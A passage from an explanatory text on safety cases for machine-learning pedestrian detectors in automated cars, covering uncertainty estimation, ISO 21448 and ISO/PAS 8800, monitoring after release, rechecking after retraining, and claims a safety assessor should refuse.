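The team could use the Good–Turing estimate to forecast how often errors will have new causes. The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If reviewers sort 20,000 errors by cause and 12 causes occur only once, about 0.06% of further errors should have a cause that is not yet on the list. The estimate depends on how finely the reviewers divide the causes, and it leaves out errors that never reach them.

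### Doubt about the argument itself

A safety case can be unconvincing even when its measurements are accurate. Burton and Herd use a 2011 method by Hawkins and colleagues to look for doubt in the safety case's context, evidence and inferences. Their example is a network that recognises pedestrians, with a detector for out-of-distribution inputs as one safeguard.

| Doubt about | Problem | How to reduce it |
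|---|---|---|
| Context | The team cannot fully define a pedestrian, so it cannot define an unfamiliar input either | Restrict the environment, or require detection of every obstacle, human or not |
| Evidence | Unfamiliar inputs are rare, so it is hard to measure how well the safeguard works | Run dedicated tests, including synthetic and altered images |
| Inference | Unfamiliar inputs may cause only a small share of failures | Test how often they occur and how often they lead to errors |

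Requiring detection of every obstacle would also cover the costume. But the car might then brake for a plastic bag, so the team would have to count the needless stops again.

Burton and Herd also grade uncertainty on four levels taken from the economist Sheila Dow. A wrapper's upper bound of 0.72% on the error rate, at 99.9% confidence, addresses the first two, which are chance in the world and statistical confidence. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete and relevant, for instance whether the recordings resemble real driving. The fourth concerns whether the team understands the structure of the problem, such as which factors belong in the wrapper's tree. More frames from the same streets would improve the statistics but would not resolve doubts at the third or fourth level.

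They conclude that a convincing argument may be possible if engineers understand the system well, even in an uncertain environment, or if an opaque network has a simple, well-defined task. If the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, they consider such an argument inconceivable with the methods of 2023, though this is a judgement rather than an experimental result. The invented car comes close to that case, so restricting its roads or simplifying its task would strengthen the safety case more than giving its error rate to another decimal place.

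### What the ISO standards require

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) requires the absence of unreasonable risk from *functional insufficiencies*. These may be in the specification, for example if nobody required the detector to recognise people in costumes, or in performance, for example if the detector works badly in rain. The standard covers emergency intervention systems, so it applies to the car. An acceptance criterion may be a number, such as one accident per so many kilometres, or a qualitative condition. The standard has separate sections on the residual risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios, and the 2022 edition added a section on activities after release.

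*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends this approach to AI. ISO explains that it cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk, because applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. The document instead provides principles for building a project-specific argument. It covers requirements for managing uncertainty, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative arguments, field data collection, and renewed validation and approval after retraining. Hazard analysis is outside its scope, so the worksheet belongs to the vehicle-level work under ISO 21448 and ISO 26262.

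Both documents are under revision. Work on the next edition of ISO 21448 began in October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from DIN, the German standards institute. The project entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* lists a working draft study from 3 July 2026.

On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two parts of a planned full standard on AI in vehicles, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 will contain definitions and Part 2 will contain general requirements. More detailed parts on methods such as machine learning are to follow. DIN also lists two related projects that began in June 2026, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. For now, manufacturers have to work with the 2022 and 2024 documents.

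### The gap between safety practice and machine learning

New standards alone will not close the gap that the National Academies describe. Safety engineers traditionally try to remove uncertainty, but a car with imperfect sensors also has to act cautiously under the uncertainty that remains. For example, it might slow down, turn up its headlights or keep well away from an unknown object that seems able to move.

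Verification is also difficult. Engineers can prove that some networks withstand certain small changes to an image, but these proofs do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on tests. The National Academies suggest testing a novelty detector by withholding some known novelties from training and measuring how many it finds. The result is valid only if those novelties are representative of future ones, which nobody can check before release. A network also tends to learn only the image features it needs for its training task, so it may represent a new object the same way as a familiar one.

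The National Academies conclude that learned components do not yet meet the standards for safety-critical systems. The statistical methods behind these components give rare events too little weight, and nobody can guarantee that the components perform equally well in all conditions. The Academies recommend a catalogue of driving scenarios, with a separate accuracy target for each. The team that verifies the component should also collect its own data.

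Their advice on separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is less convincing. They suggest using a classifier's output probabilities on held-out data to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, but the aleatoric scores in de Jong and colleagues' tests changed with the amount of training data. It is safer to follow their other suggestion and look for the physical sources of the uncertainty, then ask whether a better sensor or better labelling would remove them.

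### Finding errors after release

Burton and Herd describe an inner loop, in which the team collects data, trains, tests and analyses until the safety argument is strong enough for release. Experience on the road then starts an outer loop, which can send the team back to any of these steps.

The car can automatically record frames with high uncertainty, but errors made with low uncertainty need a different trigger. The car could save the preceding ten seconds of video when the driver brakes hard while the detector reports an empty road, or when the detector first detects a pedestrian so close to the car that the person must have been visible earlier. The team can also review a random sample of frames with low uncertainty, although this mainly finds common errors. If 3,000 independent frames contain no missed pedestrian, the miss rate per frame could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence.

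The team then investigates the cause of each error and corrects the worksheet. Suppose it had attributed a group of misses in rain to aleatoric uncertainty, but most of them disappear after training on more rainy images. The team should change the entry to "epistemic" and check other rows for the same mistake. Burton and Herd say that if the new evidence contradicts an assumption in the safety case, the manufacturer may have to restrict the system or withdraw it until the safety argument is sound again.

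### Rechecking after every change

Retraining can fix one problem and cause another. Suppose a new version of a pedestrian detector raises the detection rate by 65 percentage points for people in costumes but lowers it by 0.01 percentage points for everyone else. If one pedestrian in 100,000 wears a costume, ten million encounters include 100 people in costumes. The new version detects 65 more of them but misses about 1,000 more of the other pedestrians. A test only on people in costumes would make this look like a clear improvement. To show with 95% confidence that the new version misses at most 0.01% of ordinary pedestrians, the team would need to test it on about 30,000 independent encounters with them, even if it missed no one.

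| Change | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Error bounds for every group of conditions, using recordings kept out of training, and all score thresholds |
| New camera or lens | The same items, plus the kind of uncertainty in each worksheet row |
| New uncertainty score | Its thresholds, its diagnostic coverage and how it responds to label noise and loss of data |
| Wider operating domain | The mix of recordings, the check for leaving the domain and the response to a warning |
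| New vehicles or clothing on the streets | Whether recent error counts still stay within the bounds |

### Claims an assessor should refuse

Even when the remaining uncertainty is correctly labelled aleatoric, the manufacturer can still act on it. If the camera cannot see people beyond the headlights, for example, the manufacturer can change the sensors, the permitted roads or the speed. The evidence supports the claim that more images from the present camera would not reveal these people, but not the claim that nothing can be done.

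An assessor should also refuse the following claims.

| Claim | Objection |
|---|---|
| "The epistemic score is low, so we have enough training data" | Every model in an ensemble can share the same gap, and some evidential scores barely respond to the amount of data |
| "Each camera misses one person in 1,000, so both miss only one in a million" | A dark street or a training gap can affect both cameras, so the team has to measure how often they fail together |
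| "Our detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs" | The figure covers only the unfamiliar inputs that someone collected for the test |
| "A year on the road revealed no new hazards" | This means little if the cars recorded only frames with high uncertainty |
| "The new version makes fewer errors, so the old safety case still applies" | Errors may have increased in one group of conditions, and the old bounds describe the old network |
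| "We followed ISO/PAS 8800, so the residual risk is acceptable" | ISO provides principles for an argument, and the manufacturer still has to supply the evidence |
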